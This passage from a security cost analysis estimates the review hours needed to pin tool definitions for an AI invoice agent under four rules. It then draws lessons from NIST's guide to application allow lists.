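hours per month = questions × (5 minutes + 10% × 60 minutes) / 60
```

| Rule | Questions | Hours of review | Hours lost to false denials | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 332 | 28 | 33 | 61 |
| Pin the input schema only | 195 | 16 | 19 | 36 |
| Compatibility | 104 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| SchemaCaps | 106 | 9 | 11 | 19 |

(The totals use unrounded figures.)

Compatibility and SchemaCaps have the same cost in the table only because it leaves out the cost of an attack. Compatibility is hard to recommend because it saves almost no time and lets the widenings through.

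Every input except the pilot's rates is an assumption. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Value above | Range | Total hours, full pinning | Total hours, SchemaCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per month | 40 | 20 to 80 | 30 to 122 | 10 to 39 |
| Time per question | 5 minutes | 1 to 15 minutes | 39 to 116 | 12 to 37 |
| Share of questions that block needed work | 10% | 1% to 50% | 31 to 194 | 10 to 62 |
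| Time lost each time | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 4 hours | 36 to 161 | 11 to 51 |

Over these ranges, the share of questions that block needed work affects the cost most. A blocked task costs twelve times as much as reviewing a question, so false denials cost more than reviews once more than one question in twelve blocks needed work. Avoiding these interruptions would therefore help more than speeding up reviews. If the company installs a server itself, it can keep the approved version running until the new one passes review, so almost no questions block work. The publisher of a remote server chooses when to update it, but the company can ask for advance notice in the contract.

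The choice of servers can matter even more than these assumptions. Under full pinning, the official reference servers in the pilot needed 0.3 re-approvals per release, compared with 8.3 for the third-party ones. At the official servers' rate, 40 releases would produce 13 questions and take less than three hours in total.

The estimate is probably too high, because it includes every tool on a server, although a company needs to review only those on its list. It also counts a separate review for each of the 37 tools that gained the same two arguments, while a sensible reviewer would look at them together. But five minutes is too short for a change to send_payment, because someone should test that change with the bank's test account.

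For the invoice agent alone, the company can pin all six definitions. If the agent's servers publish two releases a month, full pinning would lead to about 17 questions, or under an hour and a half of review, even if the agent used every tool on those servers. Saving that time does not justify the risk of using the rule that takes the least work to run. SchemaCaps becomes attractive for a company with dozens of servers, mainly for tools that only read data. Even there, tools that move money or send messages should stay pinned.

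### What older allow lists can teach

Companies kept allow lists of programs long before they had AI agents. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015, NIST SP 800-167) describes much the same problem with upkeep. A list can identify a program by the hash of its file or by its publisher. Patching a program changes its hash, so a list of hashes may block the new version until someone adds the new hash. A list of publishers rarely needs changes, but it permits everything those publishers make, including old versions with known flaws.

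Sedgewick and colleagues prefer to combine signatures and hashes. The company uses the publisher's signature to check that an update is genuine, then adds the new hash to the list. They also mention "trusted updaters", services whose changes go on the list automatically. The company could treat its own software team this way for tools the team writes. Doing the same for a third-party server would mean trusting every future release, and they warn that an attacker who takes over a trusted updater can get past the list.

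The guide says an organisation should expect to need dedicated staff for an allow list, as it would for antivirus software. Even if software makes most updates, administrators must be ready to quickly correct a mistaken refusal by hand. Expensive upkeep can still be worthwhile if the list prevents incidents that would have cost more. The guide doesn't measure either cost, so it supports having a budget but can't replace the assumptions above.

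Some of its advice applies directly to agents. It recommends starting in shadow mode, then enforcing the list on a few machines before the rest. The trial should include a software update, because a product that staff must switch off to install updates may be unsuitable. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is adding one changed tool definition to the trial and timing how long the company takes to approve it.

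The guide also describes allow lists as more practical on centrally managed computers that always do the same work, and as unlikely to keep up with mobile phones, where applications change constantly. The invoice agent is more like those computers, but a general assistant that may use any of several hundred tools is more like a phone, and its owner should expect much more work than budgeted above.

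An agent's list can't do as well as the older experience suggests, because the hash of a program file covers the program's code, while the hash of a tool definition does not. The company can close much of this gap for servers it installs itself by also hashing the package and fixing the versions of the libraries it uses. It can't do this for remote servers, so pinning a remote server's definitions takes the same work and gives less protection.
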